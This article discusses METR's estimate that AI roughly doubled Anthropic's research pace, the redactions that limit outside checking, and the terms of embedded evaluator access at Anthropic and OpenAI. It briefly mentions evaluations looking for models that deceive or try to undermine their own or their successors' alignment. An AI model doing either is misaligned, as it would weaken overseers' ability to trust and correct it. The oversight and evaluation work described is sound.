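METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another described skipping fewer experiments, because ideas that used to take a day or two to implement had become quick to try.

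Even full access would not allow a controlled test of this figure, because nobody can rerun a year at Anthropic with the same staff and computers but no AI. The company can run such a test on a single agent by deleting the agent's notes and rerunning the questions.

Outsiders can at least check whether the public numbers are consistent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does this with a simple model. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Suppose the rate at which researchers find better algorithms depends equally on their labour $L$ and the computing power for experiments $C$:

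$$\text{rate} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}.$$

If $C$ stays the same, finding improvements $s$ times as fast takes $s^2$ times the labour. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because the computing power for training isn't growing any faster. That requires four to nine times the labour. Today the labour multiple might be around ten, since the easier ideas are found first.

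In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The match with Cotra's figure is weaker support than it looks, because staff voted with emoji and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If labour had twice the weight of computing power, the result would be about three to five times the labour instead of four to nine.

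### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can still examine the trend in AECI and argue about the assumptions behind it, but the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were redacted.

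Anthropic told METR that it was redacting confidential details that could help competitors speed up their work. METR reported this reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a competitor could learn a lot from knowing which kinds of research had paid off. But a reader can't judge whether a particular redaction was necessary without seeing what it covers.

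Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also says it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

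Companies can allow outside scrutiny without heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. Apart from any redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the report was about whether agents might misbehave, and a company has more to lose commercially by revealing how its research works.

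An outsider with access to a company's private statements can compare them with its public ones, even if parts are redacted. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

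The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. As Cotra explains, it applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's index has too wide a margin of error to show whether the company is above or below 2. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed it. Outsiders can't check what Anthropic expects from its next models because the company redacted those forecasts.

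In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from February and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

### Assessors inside the companies

On October 15, shortly before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

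The terms of outside assessors' access differ considerably. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the six METR staff can use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". The table compares the two arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
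|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems, with company equipment and workspace | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, and many old transcripts |
| Independence | Evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially | No payment, but OpenAI approves the staff |
| Control over the report | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions |
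| Unreleased models | METR's assessment included their scores | Transluce can't publish results about them |

The last row could matter most for claims about improvement. METR's estimate depended on scores from unreleased models, so METR couldn't have published the figure of 1.9 under Transluce's terms. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them, but the public won't. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

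Under an agreement with Apollo Research, six people will spend four months at OpenAI looking for models that try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Both organisations may say when restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also list what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of its agreement. Neither project is designed to measure how fast models improve.

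*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce expects broader access in a follow-up in early 2027. The argument for broader access is that some problems arise long before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally for months before outsiders can test the final version.

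More access won't help outsiders much if a company's claim is too vague to test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) criticises AI companies for not making structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific claims for this reason.

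A vendor selling an agent that learns from use could easily make a claim that an outside assessor could disprove if it were false. For example, it could say that after 500 sessions, the agent correctly answers at least five percentage points more of a customer's questions than the same agent with its memory erased. The vendor could publish the test result without revealing how it trains its models.
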